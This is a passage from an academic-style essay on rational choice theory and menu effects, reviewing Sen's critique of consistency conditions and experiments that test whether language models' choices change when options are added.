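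Choices can also change while the menu stays the same. Gekker reports a variation by the economist Kaushik Basu in which the acquaintance offers only tea on both occasions, but on the second takes a packet of cocaine out of his bag. The person accepts the first time and declines the second. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) describes a guest, Mike, who leaves the last apple on the plate but accepts it if the host hands it to him. He refuses it when a drunken guest hands it to him while shouting "to hell with good manners". Each time, Mike can have an apple or nothing. A choice function has only one value for each menu, so it cannot describe either person's choices.

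Sen discussed cases like Mike's in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), where he argued that people care about how they come to have something as well as what they end up with. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to hurry over and take it herself.

A defender of consistency conditions could reply that such cases are rare. Basu considers this reply but guesses that they are not rare at all in political economy.

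### Five ways to choose without an ordering

Sen's guests have motives that most people recognise, but economists have also studied general procedures that produce choices without a single ordering. The table lists five such procedures and the conditions each can break. Beta requires that if two options tie on one menu, either both or neither are chosen when more options are added to that menu. Gamma requires that an option that wins on two menus also wins on the two combined.

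| How the chooser decides | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes any option that nothing beats, with incomplete preferences | holds | can fail | holds |
| Accepts anything good enough, noticing fewer differences on longer menus | can fail | holds | holds |
| Applies two criteria in a fixed order and names one option | can fail | holds trivially | holds |
| Names the best option it notices | can fail | holds trivially | can fail |
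| Takes the best option its own rules permit | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The procedure in the first row relies on Sen's 1997 distinction between a best option, which is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and a maximal option, which nothing else on the menu beats. If the chooser can compare every pair of options, the two are the same. With incomplete preferences, a menu can have maximal options but no best one. Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not rank them, had two maximal options. Sen argues that a sensible chooser takes a maximal option rather than waiting for a best one, since either haystack is better than starving.

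Suppose a woman has a job offer in Paris at £50,000, the same job at £48,000, and a very different job in Rome that she cannot compare with either. She would accept either the lower Paris offer or Rome if those were her only options, but she would accept only Rome or the higher Paris offer if she had all three. This breaks beta, because the lower Paris offer and Rome are both acceptable as a pair, but only Rome remains acceptable when the higher Paris offer is added. Alpha and gamma always hold if an option is acceptable whenever nothing on the menu beats it. Alpha holds because removing other options cannot cause an unbeaten option to be beaten. Gamma holds because an option that nothing on either of two menus beats is also unbeaten on the combined menu.

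Her choices have the same pattern as those of the coffee drinker who could not taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the options were too similar to distinguish or too different to compare. If the observer makes her name one job each time, the record may look worse, because her choices can form a cycle. She might pick the lower Paris offer over Rome, Rome over the higher Paris offer, and the higher Paris offer over the lower one.

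The economist Herbert Simon called the second procedure satisficing. The chooser accepts every option whose value reaches some threshold, and the threshold can depend on the menu. Tyson's choosers violate alpha because they accept options from a long menu that they would reject from a shorter one.

Beta and gamma survive because these choosers notice on a short menu every difference that they notice on a longer one. If a shopper rejects a jam from a combined shelf, she has noticed a better jam there, and she would also have noticed the difference on the original shelf that held the better jam. A threshold without this restriction can break all three conditions. For example, a shopper who values three jams at 1, 2 and 3, and who expects more from a longer shelf, might accept the jam she values at 2 from either pair that includes it, but accept only the jam she values at 3 when all three are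 on the shelf, which breaks beta and gamma. Even then, the theory rules out her accepting x and rejecting y on one menu and doing the opposite on another.

In the third procedure, the chooser uses one criterion to draw up a shortlist and another to pick from it. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), describe a commuter with three routes to work. Route B has less traffic than route C, but she cannot compare the traffic on the other pairs. C is shorter than A, and A is shorter than B. She looks at traffic first and then at length:

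| Open routes | After comparing traffic | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A |
| B, C | B | B |
| A, C | A, C | C |
| A, B, C | A, B | A |

The commuter's choices from pairs form a cycle, and alpha fails because she chooses A when all three routes are open but C when only A and C are. She never changes her criteria or their order.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that two criteria can explain a set of single choices exactly when the choices satisfy gamma and a weakened form of the weak axiom. Under the weakened form, if x beats y as a pair and also wins on a large menu containing y, then y cannot win on any menu within the large one that contains both. With two criteria, an option that beats each of the others in pairs can never lose when they are all present. In the hiring decision, GPT-4o-mini picked "phone screen" over "hold" until "auto-reject" joined the list. Two criteria could explain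 this reversal only if, in the two missing pairs, the model would pick "hold" over "auto-reject" and "auto-reject" over "phone screen". With three criteria, gamma can fail on larger menus, because an option that would have eliminated a rival at the second stage may itself be eliminated at the first, and the rival may then win.

The fourth procedure is limited attention. In Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay's *Revealed Attention* (2012), the chooser has an ordering without ties but applies it only to the options she notices. The only assumption about attention is that removing an unnoticed option does not change which options she notices. Suppose a shopper prefers phone p to q and q to r. She notices both phones when a shelf holds two, but overlooks p when it holds all three. So she buys p when the only other phone is q or r, but buys q when all three are there. Her choices violate both alpha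 and gamma, although her preferences never change.

If the shopper paid attention to every product, buying q from the full shelf would be evidence that she prefers q to p. Under limited attention, we can instead infer that she prefers q to r. Removing r changes her choice from q to p, so she must have noticed r on the full shelf, and she bought q rather than r. The same reasoning would imply that GPT-4o-mini noticed "auto-reject" and preferred "hold" to it, but would not tell us how it ranks "hold" and "phone screen".

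The fifth procedure, also from Sen's 1997 paper, is a self-imposed constraint. The chooser rules out part of the menu and takes the best of the rest. A guest who wants cake but never takes the largest slice breaks alpha. She also breaks gamma, because she takes the small slice when the only other slice is the medium or the large one, but takes the medium slice when all three are there. Beta can fail too, as when a diner likes beef and fish equally but has a rule against eating beef whenever lentils are available. Adding lentils to the menu then breaks the tie in favor of fish.

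A constraint can even lead someone to choose nothing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a newspaper reader who picks the official paper when many are on sale. When the government bans every paper except that one and another that supports the government, he stops reading newspapers in protest.

### When every choice function passes

These procedures differ greatly in how much they rule out. There are 24 ways to choose one option from a set of three and one from each pair within it. An ordering can explain six of them, two criteria applied in sequence can explain 12, and limited attention can explain all 24. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) report in *Limited attention and models of choice* that, with four options, an ordering explains one in 864 choice functions, while limited attention explains 324 in 864. They therefore study narrower versions of limited attention, such as one in which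 the chooser considers only the options that are easiest to inspect.

If preferences may vary freely with the menu, nothing is ruled out. The proof takes two lines:

For any choice function C and any menu S, let R(S) be the ordering that ties the members of C(S) at the top and puts the rest of S below them.

The best options in S under R(S) are exactly C(S), so these orderings rationalise C, whatever C is.

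Describing options in more detail can have the same result. If "an apple from a basket of one" and "an apple from a basket of two" are different options, the polite guest no longer violates alpha. But if every description includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that no consistency condition can then fail. Sen himself, in a passage that Jullien quotes, calls such descriptions "quite hopeless" for comparing choices across menus, because they change whenever the menu does.

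### Which differences may count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless "home after turning down the mountains" and "home after turning down Rome" are different options. Broome would treat two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them.

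Under this rule, choices can still violate consistency conditions. An applicant on hold is in the same position whether or not the company could have rejected her automatically, so an employer has no obvious reason to treat the two cases as different options. GPT-4o-mini's reversal therefore still counts as a failure. But applying the rule requires judging which reasons for a preference are good ones, and people disagree about that. Someone who sees nothing cowardly in avoiding the Alps will think Maurice is inconsistent. Broome's rule therefore preserves the conditions by relying on values from outside the choices, as Sen said anyone would have to.

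Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a more neutral procedure, in which the observer states before testing when choosing x from one menu counts as the same act as choosing x from another. If it always does, the test is the usual one, and if it never does, every choice function passes. Otherwise, the result depends on which features of a menu the observer has allowed to matter. For the polite guest, the only relevant feature might be whether the fruit is the last of its kind.

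Bossert and Suzumura use a narrower version in which the observer lists the option-menu pairs that a norm forbids. The chooser must then take the best of the permitted options under a single relation, which may be an ordering. In the apple example, the norm forbids only taking the apple from a basket of one, and an ordering that ranks taking an apple above taking nothing explains both choices. A guest would still fail the test by taking an apple from a bowl of two apples and two pears, but a pear when the bowl also contains a banana. A norm against taking the last fruit of its kind does not explain the switch, because it permits taking an apple or a pear from either bowl.

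An observer has to specify the norm before seeing the choices, though. Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm permit at least one option on each menu, so an observer who had already seen the choices could invent a norm that forbids everything the chooser did not take. Any choice function would then pass the test.

Another difficulty is that people sometimes break their own norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who would leave the last pear but takes the last mango because he has not eaten one for five years. Bossert and Suzumura's model cannot represent this choice, because its choosers never take a forbidden option. In the broader framework, "the last mango" is a different option from "one of several mangoes", so he can weigh the rudeness of taking it against the taste.

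Bossert and Suzumura think that their theory allows Sen's criticism and the usual approach to coexist peacefully. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that such reformulations strengthen Sen's case, because nobody can write down the norm or the relevant features without first knowing what the chooser cares about. This seems right. When choices violate alpha, either the chooser was incoherent or the observer described the options wrongly, and the observer cannot tell which from the choices alone. Even the most careful description may leave out something that matters to the chooser, so the observer can conclude only that the choices are incoherent if nothing has been left out. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also reject the assumption that some hidden concern must explain every violation.

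### Counting the orderings

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, accept that a different ordering for each menu can explain any pattern of choices, and ask how few orderings would be enough. An explanation that uses fewer orderings is more informative about the chooser. The restaurant customer's choices can be explained with only two, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without, however many dishes there are.

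If a chooser picks one option from each menu drawn from N options, N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain the choices. Let b be any option the chooser does not pick from the full menu. For each other option a, write an ordering with a first and b second. Whenever the chooser picks a, the ordering headed by a explains the choice. Whenever the chooser picks b, at least one option is missing from the menu, and the ordering headed by that option explains the choice because b is the best remaining option. Kalai and colleagues prove that as N grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings approaches zero. An explanation that uses only a few orderings is therefore informative when there are many options. With three options, the number of orderings is uninformative because two can explain every possible set of choices, including GPT-4o-mini's reversal.

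Counting orderings can also make a simple rule look complicated. Always taking the second-largest of N slices requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is three for eight slices and six for 50. Always picking the middle of 100 candidates on a left-right scale requires more than 40. Kalai and colleagues admit that their measure is crude, and note that an explanation is also more convincing when it is simple to describe when each ordering applies.

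### Showing all the options first

A different proposal keeps the consistency condition but applies it only after the chooser has seen all the options. It comes from a discussion of the essay *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, which uses "IIA" for the requirement that adding C should not change a choice between A and B. (This is close to alpha and says nothing about relative odds.)

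The essay's example is a choice between two bets. Bet A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2. Bet B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1. The essay puts the chance of winning B at slightly under 25%, which makes it worth less than £7.50 on average, so A is better. The essay then adds bet C, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. This equation is true and easy to check. It shows that the smallest prime factor is 71, so B is certain to pay £30, and a sensible chooser switches from A to B.

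One commenter replied that anyone who had seen C would keep choosing B even after C was withdrawn. The essay's defence was that, in practice, offering a menu always conveys information. The discussion produced a revised condition, IIA*, under which adding C should not change the choice between A and B, provided the chooser has already processed all three. Its proposer conceded that nobody can process all possible information in a finite time, so the condition is more limited than the original.

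IIA* deals well with the tea and restaurant examples, where the extra options matter only for the information they convey, but it does not deal with manners. Sen's guest will leave the last apple even if she has watched someone else take the second one and knows everything about both. Her preference is reasonable and breaks the condition even when the menu conveys no information, although a commenter could think of no such preference. The commuter also knows all three routes, and her choice still changes when a road closes.

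This limitation makes the proposal useful for diagnosis. In the hiring task, GPT-4o-mini might have inferred something about the employer's standards from the presence of "auto-reject". To test this, an evaluator could describe all five actions in every prompt and then state which two or three are available. If the reversals disappear, the model was probably inferring something from the longer menu. If they continue, the cause is more likely something else, such as a near-tie, a criterion that depends on the menu, or a pull towards the middle of the list.

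## What happens when an option is added: experiments on language models

When a model's choice changes after an option is added, the change may be noise, in which case the model would sometimes give the other answer if asked the same question again. The change may also come from presentation, because an extra option lengthens the prompt and can move the others to new positions. Or the model may be responding to the added option itself, as Sen's polite guest responds to a second apple. In that case the change should depend on what the option is, and it should persist when the prompt is reworded or the options are reordered.

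### Similar, inferior and extreme options

Research on human choice has identified three main ways in which an added option can shift the odds between two others. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a light laptop (1.2 kg, with 10 hours of battery life) and a heavy one (2 kg, with 18 hours). Each row of this table adds a different third laptop:

| Added laptop | Effect | Which original laptop gains on the other |
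|---|---|---|
| 1.3 kg, 11 hours | Similarity | heavy |
| 1.2 kg, 8 hours | Attraction | light |
| 0.8 kg, 5 hours | Compromise | light |

In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from options that resemble it. In the compromise effect, an option gains share when a new one places it between two extremes. In the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, an option gains share when one that it clearly beats is added. The 8-hour decoy helps the light laptop, which beats it outright, whereas the heavy laptop has a longer battery life than the decoy but weighs more. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) also describes a repulsion effect, in which the decoy helps the heavy laptop instead.

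*DeepHalo* (2026) expresses these effects by splitting an option's score into parts. The score of x on a menu S is

u(x, S) = Σ v(x, T),

where the sum runs over every group T of other options on the menu, including the empty group. The term for the empty group is the score x would have on any menu. A decoy adds a positive term to the option that beats it, and a similar option adds a negative one. The compromise effect is a positive term for a pair of extremes, so it appears only when both extremes are on the menu.

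All three effects violate IIA because they change relative odds. A mixture of orderings can still produce the similarity effect, since some orderings that rank the original light laptop above the other laptops will rank the new light one higher still. But a mixture cannot produce the attraction effect if every ordering ranks the decoy below the laptop that beats it, because adding the decoy then never changes which laptop comes first. If adding a laptop raises the absolute probability of buying the original light one, the choices also violate regularity.

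The clone test adds a copy of an existing option, which is the limiting case of similarity. The economist Gérard Debreu used this idea against Luce's model in 1960. In a version told by later writers, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's model gives all three options equal weight, so the commuter now drives a third of the time. In Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, the chooser picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats. The buses share every feature that separates them from the car, so the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. A mixture of orderings gives the same result if the two buses are always ranked next to each other and each is above the other equally often.

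The test needs to measure the car's odds against the red bus and its odds against both buses together. Under Luce's model, adding the second bus leaves the car's odds against the red bus unchanged but halves its odds against the buses together. Under elimination by aspects, adding the second bus doubles the car's odds against the red bus and leaves its odds against the buses together unchanged.

### How often choices reverse

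An early experiment removed options instead of adding them. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rank the four possible answers to each of 1,140 exam questions. They then deleted one answer and asked for a ranking of the other three. They call their condition IIA, but they test whether the order of the remaining answers changes, not whether the odds between them change. On a scale where 100 means no change, the average score was between 65 and 81 when they deleted a wrong answer and between 50 and 66 when they deleted the right one.

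Exam questions are a poor test of preferences, because a model that can identify the right answer may have no preference among the wrong ones, and deleting the right answer leaves only wrong ones to rank. GPT-4o also reversed its preference in about a third of pairs when the two answers swapped places. The temperature was zero, so sampling noise cannot explain much of this, but position could easily decide between answers that the model ranks as equally bad.

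Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, tested four small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on recommending films. These are the ranges across the four models:

| Condition | Share of tests that violated it |
|---|---|
| Alpha | 37–65% |
| IIA | 30–59% |
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Beta | 4–6% |

Upadhyay concludes that the models are much more consistent when they compare pairs than when they choose from sets. Some of this contrast comes from the tests. A model that chose at random from every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. If it chose at random from three films, and then again from a pair that included its first choice, it would violate alpha 50% of the time. If it chose at random from a larger menu, and then from five of its films including the first choice, it would violate alpha 80% of the time. The transitivity figures are clearly better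 than chance, but whether the alpha figures are depends on the sizes of the menus.

The figure for beta depends on how the models answered. Beta cannot fail if a model names one film per menu, so either the models returned sets or the test used the stronger version of beta that is equivalent to alpha for single choices. That version would have failed about as often as alpha, but the reported rate for beta is roughly a tenth as high. If the sets were lists of fixed length, such as a top three, even a model with a perfect ranking would sometimes violate beta, like the editor with room for two poems. Such a model would never violate alpha, so the alpha failures are the more serious result. They could still come from noise, ties or the order of the films, which a failure rate alone cannot distinguish.

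PrefGraph found far fewer reversals in GPT-4o-mini's business decisions. Its benchmark combined five tasks, ten cases per task and five prompts, which makes 250 configurations with 15 menus each. At a temperature of zero, these were the results:

| Task | Configurations that fit one ordering | Reversals after adding a third action |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | 92% | 2 |
| Support tickets | 88% | 3 |
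| Procurement | 84% | 8 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 9 |
| Job screening | 74% | 15 |

The 37 reversals amount to about 3% of the 1,250 menus of three. According to a note on computing time, only 150 configurations had enough data, which would put the rate nearer 5%. The rates may not apply to current models, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The model also wrote the cases it judged, and PrefGraph did not test people on the same cases for comparison.

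PrefGraph then asked about every menu 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Only 8% to 12% of the menus produced mixed answers, and PrefGraph concludes that the inconsistency is structural rather than noise. This is good evidence against sampling noise as the main cause. It does not rule out presentation as a cause, because repeating a prompt keeps the wording and layout the same, while adding an action changes both.

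When the same repeated answers were tested for a mixture of orderings, their pass rate was 20 to 30 percentage points lower than that of the temperature-zero answers on the test for a single ordering. PrefGraph takes this as a sign of further inconsistency. But a single ordering is a special case of a mixture, so a mixture should be easier to fit. Sampling error may explain the drop. Suppose the model picks some action 2% of the time from both a pair and a triple that contains it. In 20 draws from each, it might pick that action once from the triple and never from the pair, which looks like a violation of regularity. Unless the test allows for sampling error, a low pass rate is weak evidence that the model is inconsistent.

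### Compromises, decoys and refusals

Most of the reversals in job screening moved towards the middle after an extreme action (automatic rejection or the fast track) was added to the menu, as in the hiring decision that violated alpha. PrefGraph calls this a compromise effect, but in that example the middle action was also listed in the middle, so its position could equally explain the model's choice.

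In content moderation, by contrast, adding a lenient action made the model stricter, the opposite of a compromise effect. If the menu offers a warning or removal of the post, adding "approve" makes the warning the middle option, so a model that favours middle options should pick the warning more often. A general preference for the middle therefore cannot explain the results of both tasks. The wording of the instructions also mattered. Six of the 15 reversals in job screening occurred under a prompt with explicit if-then rules, but every procurement case under the same kind of prompt fitted an ordering.

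In some severe moderation cases, GPT-4o-mini refused to pick any of the mild actions on offer. The benchmark counts this as a violation, but PrefGraph suggests that it is better understood as a hard constraint. If the evaluator treats refusal as an option that is always available, a single ordering can accommodate the model's choices, with the severe actions first, then refusal, then the mild actions. The choices are then consistent, and the violation comes from leaving refusal off the menu. This is the clearest case in the benchmark of a response to the options themselves, since the model refuses because of what the mild actions are.

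Several studies have tested directly for the attraction effect. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and found that adding a decoy, a candidate inferior to one of the others, made the models more likely to choose that other candidate. The effect persisted when the prompt warned against it. Irrelevant details such as the decoy's gender made it stronger, so the decoy's inferior qualifications did not explain all of it. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, report that GPT models showed similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects, though not in quite the same pattern as people.

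A decoy test works only if the decoy is inferior. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) offered models three phones, the third meant to be a worse version of the first. The first cost $800 or $900 and its battery held 3,000 or 4,000 mAh. The third cost $600, $850 or $1,000 and its battery held 2,500 or 3,500 mAh. If all combinations of these values were used, the third phone was cheaper than the first in half of them and had the bigger battery in a quarter. It was worse on both counts in only nine of the 24. Because a $600 phone is cheaper than the first, a shopper who chose differently after seeing it would not be falling for a decoy.

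### Measuring the shift apart from the noise

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran the most careful experiment on added options so far. They studied Jev, a commercial service that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, but writes no text. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. It took 299,463 calls and cost less than $7.

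Jev classified short texts, such as a bank customer's message that belongs under one of 77 headings. For each text, the researchers first offered the right label and the wrong label that Jev found most plausible. They then added a third label and measured how much the logarithm of the odds between the original two changed, in units called nats. A shift of 0.2 nats changes the odds by about 22%, and a shift of 0.5 by about 65%. They measured shifts only on the 647 texts where both original labels had a probability of at least 5% before the third was added.

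Jev gives slightly different probabilities when asked the same thing twice, so even a useless comparison would show some shift. To remove this noise, the researchers ran every menu twice and calculated

y = (L₃ − L₂)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2.

L₂ and L₃ are the log-odds on the menus of two and three, and n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the two runs of each menu. Suppose the true shift is D and the noise has variance s₂² on the smaller menu and s₃² on the larger. The first term averages D² + s₂² + s₃². The difference between two runs of one menu includes noise from both runs, so n₂² averages 2s₂² and n₃² averages 2s₃². Subtracting half their sum removes s₂² + s₃² on average, leaving y with an average of D².

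These were the results for two sets of texts with many labels. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in the last column but not in the typical shift, because the typical shift is the square root of the average y.

| Added label | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift towards the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
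| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

The typical run-to-run noise was 0.15 to 0.17, and every kind of added label moved the odds by more than noise could explain. Even an unrelated topic did so, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. But the top choice rarely changed. Adding one label changed it for 5% to 6% of all the banking messages, and adding a paraphrase changed it for 15%.

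The shifts fit the similarity effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and so helped the right one. Rajput and colleagues reject the attraction effect, which would have made the similar label help the wrong answer. But they did not test the classic decoy, because their added labels were similar to an existing label without being inferior to it. They leave inferior and extreme options to future work.

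The paraphrase served as the clone test. This table compares the predictions with what happened:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66% | 34% | |
| Luce's prediction | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

With Jev, adding the paraphrase barely reduced the right label's share, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the two wordings did not split their combined share equally, and the paraphrase got about a third of it on average. It still outscored the original wording on a quarter of the texts.

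The last column of the earlier table also helps separate responses to the options from sensitivity to presentation. By a rough calculation, the average shift accounts for about half to 70% of the squared typical shift for paraphrases, 10% to 17% for labels similar to the wrong answer, and about 5% for unrelated topics. The remainder recurs when the researchers rerun the same menu, so it isn't noise, but its direction varies from text to text. It could reflect fine differences in meaning or accidents of wording. The shift that clearly depends on the added option's meaning is therefore large for near-copies and small for everything else.

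Other checks rule out some simple effects of presentation. Giving the labels neutral names such as "Option 37" and moving their meanings into descriptions did not shrink the effect. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the probabilities by less than 0.001, so extra text had almost no effect unless it was an option. The service may process each question separately, which would make this result unsurprising. Position did matter. A label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds by 0.18 nats when listed first and by 0.10 when listed last. An experiment that always adds the new option in the same place will therefore measure the combined effect of the option's content and its position.

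### Slots, pooled prompts and longer lists

Shuffling the options is the usual remedy for effects of position, but a shuffled experiment can still produce a false menu effect. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) warns about choosers that sometimes pick a slot regardless of what is in it. Suppose a model favours the umbrella over the raincoat by 4 to 1 on every menu, but picks a slot blindly 30% of the time. With shuffling, these blind picks spread evenly over the options:

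| Menu | Umbrella | Raincoat | Apparent odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, raincoat | 71% | 29% | 2.4 to 1 |
| with a jacket the model never wants | 66% | 24% | 2.8 to 1 |
| with a poncho as popular as the other two together | 38% | 17% | 2.2 to 1 |

The odds appear to depend on the third option although the model's judgement never changes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* addresses this problem by comparing the effect of adding a near-copy with that of adding a placebo, an unrelated option that is about as strong. In its experiments, language models judge answers from several chatbots and pick the best. The near-copy is an answer from another version of the same chatbot, and the placebo is an answer from a different company's chatbot. Blind picks should affect both menus about equally, so a difference in the odds between them suggests that similarity matters.

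Blind picks may contribute to the low IIA scores in the portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster, but they cannot explain the results for Jev. If Jev picked slots blindly, an unrelated label would receive a third of those picks, but it received at most 0.1% of the probability. So Jev picked blindly at most about 0.3% of the time, far too rarely to move the odds by a fifth.

Combining answers to different prompts can also create a false similarity effect. Suppose two answers from related chatbots are each three times as likely to win as a rival's answer on one prompt, and a third as likely on another. Averaged over both prompts, the rival and the first related answer each win half of their direct contests. When the second related answer is added, the rival wins 37% of the time and the first related answer 31%. This looks like a similarity effect, but the model satisfies IIA on each prompt. Rajput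 and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the shift on each text before averaging.

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) examines recommender systems in which a language model ranks a list of candidates. Reordering the list changed which of two candidates the model ranked higher. Making the model favour every position equally on average did not reliably fix this, because a model with no overall preference for the top of the list can still judge particular pairs differently when they move.

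Longer lists make the changes larger. With four options, Jev's odds between the right and wrong labels typically differed by 0.26 nats from their values on the menu of two. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, they differed by 1.02 nats, enough to multiply or divide the odds by almost three. Unrelated labels shifted the odds against the right answer and reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

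This result is compatible with the evidence cited in *Associative Networks in Decision Making* that menu effects in people weaken as menus grow, because the figures for Jev add up the effects of all the extra labels. The first added label typically moves the odds by about 0.2 nats, and 253 together move them by only about 1, so the effect of each further label must shrink.

Models that write text also become less stable on long menus. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compares answers to legal questions with different numbers of options. On questions with 32 options, Jev changed its choice between versions of the same question in about 70% of cases, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 65% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 98%. On questions with four options, Jev changed its choice in only about 21% of cases. However, the 32-option and four-option menus came from different questions, and those with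 32 options may have been harder.

### From labels to preferences

Rajput and colleagues could remove the effect by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether each label fitted the text, instead of offering a list. Adding options then moved the ratio of the yes-probabilities by less than 0.02 nats. But Jev was less accurate without seeing the alternatives. The label with the highest yes-probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the list, and 15.6 points less often with 128 options.

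They found the same trade-off in Kev-4B, a small model that scores each option independently and then converts the scores into probabilities. It almost satisfied IIA, with shifts of 0.01 to 0.03 nats, so adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer drew considerable probability away from the right one, much as adding a blue bus lowers the predicted share of people who drive in Luce's model. On the hardest texts, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

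These experiments concern beliefs about a right answer, so they carry over to preferences only in part. A classifier divides its probability among competing hypotheses, and a new label can show where one category ends and another begins. Suppose the labels are "card not working" and "payment problem", and someone adds "declined card payment". The new label suggests that "payment problem" covers something else, so the classifier should adjust its probabilities. The label conveys information, as the cocaine did in Sen's tea example. Adding a third joke usually gives a model no information about what the first one means, so a shift in the odds between the first two would need a different explanation.

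The loss of accuracy from scoring options separately also has no equivalent for preferences. A bank message has a correct heading, so the researchers could tell that comparing the options worked better. An evaluator who asks which task a model would rather do has no correct answer to check against. If the model's scores are stable when it is asked about each task separately, but its choices from a menu are not, the evaluator cannot conclude that the scores are its real preferences.

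The experimental method does carry over to evaluating preferences. An evaluator can repeat each menu to measure the noise, put the new option in every position, replace names with neutral ones and compare near-copies with placebos. The shifts may well be larger than Jev's. Rajput and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base by putting all the options in its prompt and reading off the probability of each, which is close to how many preference studies work. One added option typically moved the odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. But this small model wasn't trained to follow instructions, and it chose correctly between two labels only 55% of the time, so its odds had little to do with the content. A capable chat model might do much better.

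### Newer models and longer reasoning

Recent models still respond strongly to context when the menu stays the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts described shopping for pleasure, such as buying a treat after earning a small reward, and others described shopping for a practical reason, such as replacing a worn-out item. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the more expensive product when the prompt described shopping for pleasure.

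The effect was largest when the model was otherwise undecided and shrank as its choice became more certain. Near-ties could explain this, but noise could not, because every model moved in the predicted direction. The results also fit poorly with the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues were testing, in which a pleasurable setting makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A model can therefore show the same shift as people for different reasons, which is also a reason to be cautious about calling GPT-4o-mini's reversals a compromise effect.

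Reasoning before answering does not reliably remove these influences. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made four Qwen models more sensitive to context. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on six other biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that did not reason. Allowing up to 8,192 tokens of thought did not reliably help. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, the estimated position bias grew in all four, rising from 0.172 to 2.628 for Llama 3.1 8B and reversing direction for Qwen 3 8B. In PrefGraph's benchmark, 43 of 50 configurations fitted an ordering when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 40 of 50 under the barest prompt.

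The clearer benefit of reasoning in *Sparks of Rationality* is that models conform better to the axioms of expected utility. None of these axioms is about adding an option to a menu. The independence axiom, which is easily confused with independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third not change the preference between them. Reasoning may help with gambles because the model can calculate their expected values, whereas no calculation settles whether a better knife is worth an extra $20.

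No published experiment appears to have added options to the menus of a frontier model with reasoning both off and on. The experiment with the 18 watches comes closest, because GPT-6 Luna's choices there fitted no mixture of orderings, but a single measure of misfit does not show which watches caused it. A direct test could start with pairs of tasks that a model is nearly undecided between and add a near-copy of one task, an inferior version of it, an extreme task or an unrelated task of about the same appeal. The test would shuffle the order of the options and repeat every menu. If the model's choices then shifted differently depending on the kind of task added, it would be responding to the options themselves. Similar shifts from all four kinds would suggest that it was responding to the length of the list.

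## Three accounts of what a preference is

GPT-4o-mini chose a phone screen over putting a candidate on hold, but chose the hold when automatic rejection was also an option. Whether it prefers one to the other depends on what a preference is, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

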